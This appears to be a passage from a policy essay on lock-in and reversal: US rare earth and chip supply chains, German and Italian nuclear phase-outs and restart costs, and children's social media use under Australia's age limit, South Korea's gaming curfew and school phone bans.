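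The Mountain Pass mine in California was once the world's leading source of rare earths. Its owner, Unocal, paid more than $1.4 million in fines and settlements after waste spills, and closed the mine in 2002, when prices were low. By 2005, 96% of rare earth mining took place in China, according to SBC Sentinel's *Mountain Pass Rare Earth Mine In Northeast Mojave Desert Operating Again* (2021).

Molycorp restarted mining in 2010 and invested about $1.5 billion, but went bankrupt in 2015, according to NS Energy. Rare earth prices had soared when China cut its exports, then collapsed, and Molycorp's new processing plant had struggled to reach its planned output. MP Materials bought the site in 2017 and reopened the mine. It sent the concentrate to China for separation, and continued to send much of it there after it began separating NdPr itself in 2023.

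The United States had a working rare earth mine but still depended on China, which controls more than 90% of the world's processing. In April 2025, during a trade dispute, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets. MP Materials, the mine's operator, stopped sending its concentrate to China, partly because of China's 125% tariff on American goods, according to Fortune.

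In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of MP's shares, lend it $150 million and guarantee it $110 per kilogram of NdPr for ten years. If the market price is lower, the department pays MP the difference. The guaranteed price was more than $40 above the Chinese benchmark, according to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). The department also guaranteed MP a minimum revenue from a large magnet factory the company is building in Texas.

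Deese, Khan and Reese (2026), in *Concentrating Risk Without Promoting Resilience*, estimated the subsidy in each part of the deal.

| Part of the deal | Estimated subsidy (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Loan | 7 |
| Shares and options to buy more | −360 |
| NdPr price floor | Over 1,500 |
| Guaranteed magnet revenue | 280 |
| Total | About 1,500 |

The shares count as a gain to the government mainly because MP's share price roughly doubled after the deal. The total could range from $0.9 billion to $2.7 billion, depending mostly on future prices. Deese and colleagues accept that the deal makes a supply failure less likely, but they object that it gives a great deal of help to one company and none to its potential competitors. They would prefer a price guarantee that any producer could bid for.

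MP produced 1,018 tonnes of NdPr in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, according to *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). The market price had risen to about $100 per kilogram, so MP expected only about $8 per kilogram from the government in the fourth quarter. It also expected to deliver its first magnets to General Motors that quarter and to start commercial production of dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. The Texas factory should open in late 2028, 26 years after Unocal closed the mine.

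### Advanced chips in Arizona

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. In 2020 it announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix, Arizona. The US government later awarded it up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act of 2022, in addition to tax credits. The first factory began volume production in the last quarter of 2024. TSMC has since raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion.

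TSMC had built an American factory before, in Washington State in the 1990s. According to SemiAnalysis, the factory took four years to run normally, and its profit margins stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan on the same products. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later said that expecting similar costs had been "extremely naive".

How much more it costs to make chips in Arizona than in Taiwan depends on what is counted. TSMC's finance chief said in July 2026 that a factory costs four to five times as much to build in the United States as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. But processing a wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, costs less than 10% more, according to an estimate in Xataka On's *TSMC Has Always Claimed Making Chips in the U.S. Is More Expensive*. Both figures could be roughly right, because much of the cost of a wafer comes from machines that cost about the same everywhere.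 TSMC's Arizona business lost $1.25 billion over four years and then made a profit of NT$16.14 billion (roughly $500 million), according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle*.

Chipmaking in Arizona still depends on Taiwan. In 2025 TSMC sent chips made in Arizona for Apple, Nvidia and AMD to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which connects chips to each other and to the rest of a device (TrendForce, 2025). In July 2026 it was still preparing to build its first packaging plant in Arizona. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, come from the Netherlands. Arizona also lags behind Taiwan in technology. TSMC plans to start making 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027, almost five years after it started in Taiwan.

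TSMC also brought many experienced engineers from Taiwan. Their tacit knowledge made the Arizona project easier than rebuilding lost capacity from nothing, much as American engineers had helped at Barrow.

### Is American manufacturing recovering?

US manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, while total employment fell by 6,000 (Smith, 2026, *November Jobs Report*). Manufacturing employment has risen by 117,000 since a low in December 2025, according to official figures in the National Business Daily (2026). This gain is less than 3% of the net loss since 2000, when manufacturers employed about 17 million people.

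Even this small recovery is uncertain. Chinn (2026) points out in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* that figures from the payroll company ADP are essentially flat. The official figures also show very little recovery among production workers, as distinct from managers and other staff.

Investment grew much faster than employment. Spending on factory construction roughly tripled between 2021 and mid-2024, to about $240 billion a year, then declined in 2025. Subsidies for chips and clean energy probably explain much of the increase, but not all of it. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory two years before the CHIPS Act, though it expected government support, and demand for AI chips later gave it another reason to expand. Modern chip factories employ few people relative to their cost, so a construction boom doesn't necessarily create many permanent jobs.

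The evidence for tariffs is weaker. Reviewing earlier research, Autor and colleagues conclude that tariffs appear ineffective against regional job losses. One study they cite, by Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, found that the 2018 tariffs reduced manufacturing employment on balance, because other countries retaliated and American factories had to pay more for imported parts. These findings may not apply to the much larger tariffs of 2025. The job gains of 2026 do not settle the question either, because the Supreme Court struck down some of those tariffs early in the year and the government replaced them with others.

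### Unable to rebuild, or unwilling to pay?

A country may leave an industry abroad because it is better off that way, which would not count as lock-in. The overall US gain from trade with China, including cheaper goods, was positive but small, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*. But the gains and losses often went to different people, and even on generous estimates of what consumers saved, average real income fell in many commuting zones.

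The clearest way to tell whether producers are unable or unwilling to make something is to offer them enough money. If they then supply good products quickly, the obstacle was cost. If their products are late or faulty despite the money, as with Fogbank, they lack skills or suppliers. Changes in the cost gap also help identify its cause. A gap caused by inexperience should shrink as producers learn, but one caused by wages or building rules may not.

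In Arizona, the obstacle now seems to be mostly cost. According to Wang and Kuo's *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*, TSMC's chief executive said in January 2026 that key performance measures there were approaching Taiwan's. Building there is still far more expensive. TSMC's progress does not show that an American company could have done the same without TSMC's engineers.

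Mountain Pass is a less clear test, because MP was already increasing its output before the price guarantee began in October 2025. Still, the estimated subsidy of $1.5 billion is less than $5 per American. The United States could easily have afforded that earlier, so it seems to have depended on Chinese processing for so long more because it was unwilling to pay than because it was unable to rebuild.

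The distinction matters less in an emergency, because even a well-funded factory takes time to build. A carmaker that ran out of magnets in 2025 could not wait for a plant due to open in 2028. A country that declines to pay for spare capacity in normal years may therefore be unable to replace its imports when they stop, unless it has a stockpile or another foreign supplier.

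## Phasing out a working technology: nuclear power in Germany and Italy

Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power by political decision, although most of their reactors still worked. Nobody made such a decision about the whole industries that the United States lost as companies moved factories abroad one at a time. In both Germany and Italy, politicians later tried to bring nuclear power back. The two cases therefore provide evidence about whether a country can stop using a technology and whether it can later restore it. Whether either country was right to close its reactors is a separate question.

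### Germany's changes of course

In June 2000 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the electricity companies to phase out nuclear power. Parliament turned the agreement into law in 2002 and changed that law three times.

| In force | Decision | Effect on the reactors |
|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | First phase-out | No new plants; each reactor could produce a fixed further amount of electricity, based on a life of about 32 years |
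| December 2010 | Extension | Eight more years for the seven oldest reactors, 14 for the other ten |
| August 2011 | Second phase-out | Eight reactors lost their right to operate at once; the other nine got closing dates between 2015 and 2022 |
| December 2022 | Short extension | The last three could run until April 15, 2023, on the fuel they already had |

Chancellor Angela Merkel's government passed both the 2010 extension and the 2011 phase-out. The extension was three months old when the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011, caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days, Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and on June 30 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 513 to 79 for the new phase-out. The short extension of 2022 came after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Germany feared an energy shortage.

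The first two changes of course were quick because they affected only how long working reactors could run. If the Bundestag had changed course again in 2012, the owners could have kept running nine of the reactors without repairing anything.

### What made the phase-out possible

Before Fukushima, Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). It had other power stations, links to its neighbours' grids and nearly 12 years to replace the rest. In that time, renewables grew from about a fifth of its electricity to almost half. Electricity is the same whatever its source, so households and factories did not have to change any equipment, unlike networks moving from IPv4 to IPv6.

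The German government had to deal with only four companies, E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall, which controlled the reactors and all had other business to fall back on. They still went to court. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 law, but ruled that the companies deserved compensation for electricity that the 2002 law had promised they could produce and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.43 billion.

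| Company | Compensation (millions of euros) |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 |
| RWE | 880 |
| EnBW | 80 |
| E.ON | 42.5 |

In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case. The extension lasted only months but still raised the cost, because companies had begun spending money based on it.

### What the closures cost

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha produced the best-known estimate of the wider costs of the closures that followed Fukushima. They used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They compared these predictions with what happened and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They then estimated how many people the extra air pollution killed.

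Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year. The version published in 2022 in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths. They judged the benefits of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste to be much smaller.

Jarvis and colleagues' estimate rests on the assumption that wind and solar power would have grown just as fast if the reactors had stayed open. If the phase-out strengthened political support for renewables, some of the coal power that the phase-out added early on was offset later, and the true cost is lower than estimated.

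Opponents of nuclear power point out that Germany generated less electricity from fossil fuels after its last reactors closed. Campaign slides by the environmental group Bund Naturschutz, citing the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, show fossil-fuel generation falling from 208.6 to 154.4 terawatt-hours in the year after April 15, 2023. This is evidence against the idea that Germany simply burned more coal instead. However, the slides attribute the fall partly to lower consumption, lost exports and higher imports. Fossil generation might have fallen further with the three reactors still running, but the slides only compare one year with the next and do not estimate this.

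### What restarting a German reactor would require

Restarting the reactors would first require changing the law. The 2011 law ended each reactor's right to produce power, and the Atomic Energy Act obliges owners to dismantle closed plants without delay. The Bundestag could repeal both provisions, but the plants might still not qualify for a licence. Wolfgang Renneberg, a former head of reactor safety at the federal environment ministry, argued in an opinion published by an anti-nuclear campaign that a restarted plant would have to meet current safety standards and that the old plants do not meet them (Renneberg 2025). According to the Social Democrats, the last three plants had also gone 14 years without a full periodic safety review when they closed.

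Fuel is a smaller problem. Germany still has a uranium enrichment plant at Gronau and a fuel factory at Lingen, according to *Statusbericht Kernenergie in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2025* (Bredberg, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a report for the federal nuclear waste office. A restarted reactor would need a new load of fuel, because the last three reactors to close had nearly used up theirs.

Staff are scarcer. About 220 of the operator's employees remained at Isar 2 in Bavaria in March 2025 to dismantle the plant, according to the Bavarian environment ministry's *Rückbau und Möglichkeit der Reaktivierung der bayerischen Atomkraftwerke* (2025). In June 2026, former plant managers wrote to the government in favour of restarts and pointed out that reactors of German or similar design exist in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina. Some of the experience therefore survives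 abroad, as submarine expertise did when the Barrow shipyard needed help.

The state of the equipment varies widely. Most of the table comes from the federal government's annual report on dismantling, *Bericht nach § 7 des Transparenzgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), which describes most plants as they were at the end of 2024. The entry for Neckarwestheim 2 is from August 2026.

| Plant | Lost right to operate | Dismantling licence | State of the plant |
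|---|---|---|---|
| Emsland | April 2023 | September 2024 | Preparing to remove the parts inside the reactor vessel |
| Isar 2 | April 2023 | March 2024 | Main steam pipes removed |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | April 2023 | April 2023 | Main coolant pipes and pumps coming out |
| Grafenrheinfeld | June 2015 | April 2018 | Reactor vessel cut up, cooling towers blown up |
| Krümmel | August 2011 | June 2024 | Cutting of parts inside the reactor vessel began in October 2024 |

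Krümmel lost its right to operate almost four years before Grafenrheinfeld closed, but much more of it was left because its owner applied for a dismantling licence only in 2015 and did not get it until 2024. How hard it is to restart a reactor depends on how much of it has been dismantled, which is only loosely related to how long it has been off.

Even a part that is still in place may be unusable. An operator has to prove that a pump or valve is safe, partly with an unbroken record of inspections and maintenance. In August 2026, the environment ministry of Baden-Württemberg explained that once a plant closes for good, many parts no longer have a safety function and inspectors stop checking them (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Stopp des Rückbaus und anschließende Wiederinbetriebnahme der Kernkraftwerke*, 2026). To restart the plant, the owner would have to replace such parts or test them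 again.

Finally, a restart needs a company willing to do it. EnBW, which owns Neckarwestheim 2, says a return to nuclear power would be unprofitable and the dismantling of the plant is practically irreversible. The former managers accept that the present owners have no interest in a restart under current rules, but they think other investors would come forward if the law changed.

### How much would a restart cost?

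The Radiant Energy Group, a consultancy, and Nuklearia, a German pro-nuclear association, published the most detailed estimates in June 2026. They concluded that Germany could bring back up to 14 reactors. Their figures for two plants in Baden-Württemberg show how the cost of restarting a reactor rises as dismantling proceeds.

| | Neckarwestheim 2 | Philippsburg 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | April 2023 | December 2019 |
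| Cost of restart | €1.7 billion | €4.4 billion |
| Time needed | 47 months | 63 months |
| Cost of electricity per megawatt-hour | €38–42 | €55–66 |

If work began in January 2027, as Radiant assumes, Neckarwestheim 2 would be ready around the end of 2030 and Philippsburg 2 in 2032. Philippsburg no longer has its cooling towers. A converter station that brings wind power from northern Germany now stands on the site, and EnBW is building a large battery there. A restored plant would have to fit around both.

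Radiant put the total for 12 gigawatts of capacity at about €19 billion, according to *Aktueller Stand des Rückbaus deutscher Kernkraftwerke* (Schmidt, Holm and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions to the government from members of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). KernD, the nuclear industry association, gave a similar estimate of €1–3 billion and about three years for each recently closed plant.

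These estimates may well be too low. The Greens objected in a Bundestag committee that the figures came from lobby groups, not from the plants' owners. They also cited the French reactor Flamanville 3, whose cost rose from €3.3 billion to €23.7 billion. A restart should be less prone to such overruns, because Flamanville 3 was a new design built from scratch, but a partly dismantled plant is harder to survey in advance than an intact one.

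### The German government's position

Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious mistake in January 2026 but has since described it as irreversible, according to a speech by the AfD member Paul Schmidt (Schmidt (2026), in *New Nuclear Power Plants*). In May a Bundestag committee rejected an AfD motion to stop dismantling the plants and appoint experts to study restarts, with every other party voting against it (Bundestag (2026), *Einsetzung einer Expertenkommission zur Prüfung der Wiederinbetriebnahme abgeschalteter Kernkraftwerke*). Merz's Christian Democrats said the AfD had neglected safety, waste disposal and renewable energy, and the Social Democrats said dismantling was too far advanced. Because the other parties generally refuse to support AfD motions, the vote is weak evidence of their views on restarts.

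"Irreversible" here is mostly a matter of cost and willingness. Engineers could rebuild almost any of these plants if somebody paid enough, even if that meant building a new one on the same site. The government of Baden-Württemberg called a return to the old plants theoretically conceivable but not realistic. In January 2025 the government of Bavaria said that the longer dismantling continued, the more a restart would cost (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2025). A government that wants to keep the option but lets dismantling continue is therefore gradually giving it up.

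Dismantling went on through 2026. ntv's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage* (2026) reports that the operator at Isar was considering future uses for the site, possibly including nuclear fusion. The debate has also continued, and in late November a group of experts again called for Germany to return to nuclear power (Euronews, *Kernenergie als Lösung*, 2026).

### Italy's two referendums

Italy closed its plants much earlier, after a referendum on three technical questions, none of which was whether to close them. In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted to abolish payments to towns that accepted a nuclear plant, the government's power to choose a site over local objections, and the right of the state electricity company, Enel, to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Between 72% and 81% voted yes on each question.

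The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general. One of Italy's four plants had already stopped in 1978, and the other three produced no power after the late 1980s. The last two formally closed in 1990. The government also stopped construction of two reactors at Montalto di Castro and had a fossil-fuel power station built there instead. The shutdown went much further than the repeal voters had approved, but it was easier than in Germany because nuclear power supplied only about 5% of Italy's electricity.

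The decision stood for 22 years. In 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law to allow new plants, and Enel planned to build four reactors with the French company EDF, the first by 2020. Opponents gathered enough signatures for a referendum. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended its plans that spring, partly to avoid the vote, but the courts let it go ahead in June. About 94% voted to repeal the law, on a turnout of 55%.

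By then, returning to nuclear power meant starting almost from the beginning. The old plants were small, outdated and partly dismantled, so nobody proposed to restart them. Italy would have had to import the reactor design, set up a new safety regulator and train many of the staff. Some expertise had survived because Enel ran reactors in Slovakia and Spain and the Italian engineering firm Ansaldo worked on plants in other countries. It is unknown whether that would have been enough, because voters ended the attempt before construction began.

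Giorgia Meloni's government is trying again to revive nuclear power in Italy. In October 2025 it approved an enabling bill, under which Parliament would set the principles and authorise the government to write the detailed rules. The bill covers new kinds of reactor, including small ones that factories could build in series, and would create a new safety authority. Ministers argue that the two referendums concerned older technology and do not rule out the new designs. Italy has still not finished dismantling its four old plants or chosen a permanent site for their waste.

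### Reactors that stayed intact

Belgium repealed its phase-out before all its reactors had closed. A 2003 law limited each reactor to 40 years and would have closed all seven by 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government negotiated a ten-year extension for the two newest, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Three reactors had already closed by then. Two more still closed later that year because their owner, Engie, had planned for closure and did not want to continue. The AfD told the Bundestag committee in May 2026 that Belgium had since stopped dismantling its closed plants, which would at least keep a restart possible.

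Japan has gone furthest in bringing reactors back. It had 54 before the Fukushima disaster, and by May 2012 all of them were off. The government left most owners free to restart their reactors if they met stricter safety rules, which a new regulator set in 2013. The companies kept their licences, much of their staff and their maintenance routines, and built sea walls and backup power supplies. By early 2026 they had restarted 15 reactors. The fifteenth, unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, had been idle for almost 14 years, longer than Germany took to close its last nine reactors. But owners have scrapped more than 20 of the original 54, often because the upgrades would have cost more than an old reactor was worth.

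The owner of the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan shut it down for economic reasons in May 2022 and sold it weeks later to Holtec, a decommissioning company that planned to dismantle it. Holtec soon decided to restart the plant instead, with a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion and $300 million from the state. The fuel had been removed, but major dismantling had not begun. In August 2025 Palisades became the first American reactor to return to operating status after entering decommissioning. About two years of neglect had damaged the plant. Inspections in 2024 found signs of cracking in more than 1,000 steam generator tubes, which Holtec had to repair.

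Owners can replace much of the equipment in a reactor that has been shut down. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government company, shut down unit 1 at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1985 and restarted it in 2007, after spending nearly $2 billion and replacing many of its pipes, pumps and cables. It had kept the licence throughout, and experienced staff were running two similar reactors at the same plant.

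The reactor vessel, a steel container weighing hundreds of tonnes, is much harder to replace. Neutrons from years of operation have made it radioactive, few factories can forge a new one, and the reactor building was built around the original. A restart is a very large repair while the vessel is intact, but once workers have cut it up, a restart is closer to building a new plant, with a 1980s design, inside an old, contaminated building.

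### What it would cost to keep the option

A government that closes a plant could pay the owner to keep it intact for a while in case the country wants it back. Suppose a restart would cost €2 billion, a new plant of the same size would cost €10 billion, and there is a 10% chance that the country will want the capacity within ten years. Keeping the old plant would then have a 10% chance of saving €8 billion, so it would be worth up to €800 million, or €80 million a year. If the chance were 1%, it would be worth up to €8 million a year, which would not pay for the staff.

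Since 2017, German law has required owners of closed reactors to start dismantling them promptly. Before then, owners could seal a reactor and leave it for decades, as the owner of an older plant at Lingen did from 1988 to 2015. There were good reasons to dismantle promptly. Staff who had run a plant knew where the contamination was, and the owner still had the money to pay for the work. Sealing the plant would have left people who had never operated it to find the contamination and pay for the work. These reasons had nothing to do with preventing a restart. Sealing also would not have kept the reactor ready to run, because that requires continued maintenance, inspections and trained operators.

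## Use held in place by other users: children, smartphones and social media

Ending children's use of social media requires the children themselves to change what they do, whereas households went on using electricity as before when Germany closed its reactors. Each child's choice also depends on what the others choose. A *collective trap* is a situation in which people use a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody did. People in a collective trap wait for one another to leave, much as networks were slow to adopt IPv6 because each gained little until others had adopted it too.

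### What students would pay for everyone to leave

The best evidence for such a trap comes from experiments on TikTok and Instagram with American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four researchers put the sample at more than 1,000 students (Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth, 2026).

Economists usually measure what a product is worth to people by how much they would have to be paid to give it up. The researchers measured this for a four-week break, with real money at stake. They then asked how much students would want if fewer people on campus were using the app, and finally if everyone on campus, including themselves, had to stop. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* gives the average amounts for TikTok users.

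| What happens for four weeks | Average answer |
|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Would need to be paid $55 |
| The student leaves when fewer others on campus use TikTok | Would need to be paid $39 |
| Everyone on campus leaves | Would pay $24 |

If a month in which nobody on campus has TikTok is valued at $0, the present situation is worth −$24 to the average user, who would pay $24 for such a month. Leaving while everyone else stayed would make that user another $55 worse off, at −$79. Staying is the better of an individual's two options, but both are worse than a shutdown, which no individual can choose. Students who refuse $50 to leave are therefore not necessarily glad that TikTok exists.

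An earlier draft from 2023 found a weaker version of the same pattern for Instagram. Users needed to be paid $47 to leave Instagram on their own, but would pay $10 for everyone to leave. In that draft, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed. Students without a TikTok account would pay $67 on average to have the others leave, which is more than users would pay. But a large minority of TikTok users, and about half of Instagram users, did not want the app gone and would lose something if it shut down.

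Habit could explain part of the result. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, and people who struggle to stop might therefore welcome a shutdown. Handel and colleagues, however, identify fear of missing out as a key reason for using the apps. In *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, Donaldson (2026) describes University of New South Wales research that reaches a similar conclusion, that a platform can keep users without addicting them as long as leaving is worse than staying. Bursztyn's registered plan (2025) also included a comparison with navigation apps, which are useful whether or not one's friends have them.

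The students were adults considering a month without one app on one campus. Children might answer differently about a ban that lasts for years. The experiments still show why asking individual families to opt out may fail even when many want to. Some parents try to solve this by acting together. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14, and the promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed.

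### Australia's minimum age

Australia tried to get all children under 16 off social media at once. Parliament passed a law in November 2024, eight days after the government introduced it, and gave platforms a year to prepare. Since December 10, 2025, platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

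A platform can estimate a user's age from information it already has, such as the birth date on the account and the user's activity. If the user seems too young, it can ask for an identity document or for a selfie from which software estimates age. It must not make a government document the only option.

eSafety's March 2026 progress report, *Social Media Minimum Age*, found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed. If a selfie check wrongly passes a 15-year-old 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, a child who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting through (1 − 0.8⁵). The Minister for Communications' *Tech giants warned step social media laws or face significant fines* also lists as a failing that children who lost an account could often open another immediately.

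Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. These figures overstate how many children left, because many had several accounts and some accounts were inactive. Surveys give a better estimate. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents from just before the law took effect until March and April 2026.

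| Share of children or parents | Before | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who said most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who said those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who did not know their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

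The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. Some of the remaining use is legal, because the law covers accounts and anyone can watch YouTube without one. The survey had no comparison group, and children may have kept prohibited accounts secret. But the children were a few months older at the second survey, and use normally rises at that age, so the law may have reduced use by slightly more than the measured fall.

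Most of the children who kept accounts did so without much effort. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. The results are therefore a poor test of what a well-enforced age limit would do.

Changes in what children believed about their peers may matter more than the fall in accounts. In the American experiments, students would leave TikTok for $16 less when fewer others were using it. If Australian children come to believe that fewer of their friends are on social media, staying off should become easier. For now, children who obey the law while most of their friends don't may be worse off than before it passed. Some activity also moved elsewhere. The share of children using Pinterest, which eSafety did not list as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children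 used messaging services and online games more often.

Other evidence suggests that most children stayed on the platforms. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that a study in the British Medical Journal found 85% of its 12- to 17-year-old participants still used restricted platforms. The study was small, with 408 participants according to Kampmark's *Adding to failure* (2026), and its age range includes people old enough to have accounts legally.

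The government responded in June by announcing plans to strengthen the law (Associated Press, *Australia plans to strengthen laws banning children from social media*, 2026). By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026). The Minister for Communications has put the maximum fine at A$49.5 million, although Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) gave it as A$99 million.

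The High Court could still strike the law down. On November 3 and 4, 2026, it heard challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, but it has not yet ruled. Both challengers argue that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. The government's lawyer called the burden on speech "indirect and modest", since children can still see some content without an account.

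Many governments followed Australia before they knew how its law was working. By July 2026, the news agency AFP counted more than 20 countries that had adopted or proposed limits on children's use of social media, and five had limits in force (Hürriyet Daily News, *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*). Britain plans a ban for under-16s (ABC News, *The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026), and the United Arab Emirates set its limit at 15 (Tusing, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*, 2026). Brazil's milder rule requires platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to their parents'.

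### South Korea's gaming curfew

South Korea tried a narrower restriction on children's internet use and later withdrew it. From November 2011, companies had to block under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Children could get around the curfew by logging in with a parent's identity number. Choi and colleagues (2018, *Journal of Adolescent Health*) used national surveys of teenagers and found that the curfew had no meaningful lasting effect on internet use or sleep.

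The curfew was also out of date within a few years, because it largely exempted phone games, which were a small part of the market in 2011 but became the way most children played. The Constitutional Court upheld the curfew in 2014. It was finally repealed after *Minecraft*, a building game popular with children, became adults-only in South Korea in 2021. Its owner, Microsoft, had moved players to a new account system and did not adapt that system to enforce the curfew on Korean children. Parents and players protested, the government announced in August that it would abolish the curfew, and the National Assembly voted for repeal in November. Families can still ask companies to block a child's account at hours they choose.

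South Korea repealed the curfew because it achieved little and annoyed people, without first settling whether late-night gaming harmed children. Australia's law could fail in the same way if children move to services it doesn't cover, but the minister can change its coverage by issuing a new rule. The minister did so in March 2026, tying the definition of a restricted platform more closely to addictive or otherwise harmful design features.

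### Phone bans in schools

A school phone ban applies the same idea for a few hours a day. All the pupils in a class put their phones away, so none of them misses messages that the others are reading. Schools can also enforce a ban more easily than a platform can check ages, because teachers can see the phones.

Bans reduce phone use in school, but not necessarily at other times. For the SMART Schools study (2025), Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 20 English schools that restricted phones and 10 that allowed recreational use. Pupils in the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less a day on their phones during school hours, and about 30 minutes less on social media. Their total use over the day was not detectably lower.

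The study found no difference in wellbeing either. On a scale from 14 to 70, pupils in the restrictive schools scored 0.48 points lower (95% confidence interval −2.05 to 1.06), so a benefit of much more than one point is unlikely. Sleep, exercise and attainment in English and maths were also similar. But schools chose their own policies, and those with the worst problems may have been the most likely to restrict phones, which would hide a benefit.

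The evidence on test scores is more encouraging. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (2025), the economists David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a large Florida school district that banned phones after a 2023 state law. They compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where pupils had used them less, since the ban should have had more effect where use was heavy. Test scores rose by roughly one percentile in the second year. Unexcused absences fell, which may explain a large part of the gain. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black pupils, and then began to fall. An evaluation after a few months would therefore have recorded the rise in suspensions but missed the later gain in test scores.

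A randomised trial gives stronger evidence, though for older students. Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) had colleges in India collect phones at the start of some classes and not others. Among nearly 17,000 students, collecting phones raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Earlier studies of schools had mixed results. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) found that phone bans raised test scores in England, mainly among low-achieving pupils, but a later study in Sweden that used a similar method found no effect.

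The studies suggest that bans cut phone use during lessons and may raise grades slightly. They do not show that bans during school hours make children happier, and children can still use social media in the evening.

### The dispute over harm

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety that began in many countries in the early 2010s. He thinks they did so by cutting into sleep and time with friends, and by exposing girls in particular to constant comparison with others. Because he thinks it is hard for any one child to give them up while others keep using them, he recommends shared rules, including no social media before 16 and no phones in schools.

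The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that the evidence does not support this explanation. She argued that most studies find small associations or none, and that young people who are already struggling may use social media more. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If half of adolescents were heavy users and half were light users, the average wellbeing of the two groups would differ by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

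Haidt objects that such averages mix social media with television and computer games, and girls with boys, and so hide larger effects on girls who use social media heavily. He also argues that studies of individuals miss harm to whole groups. A girl who stays off Instagram may still be lonely because her friends are on it, and comparing her with them would make Instagram look harmless.

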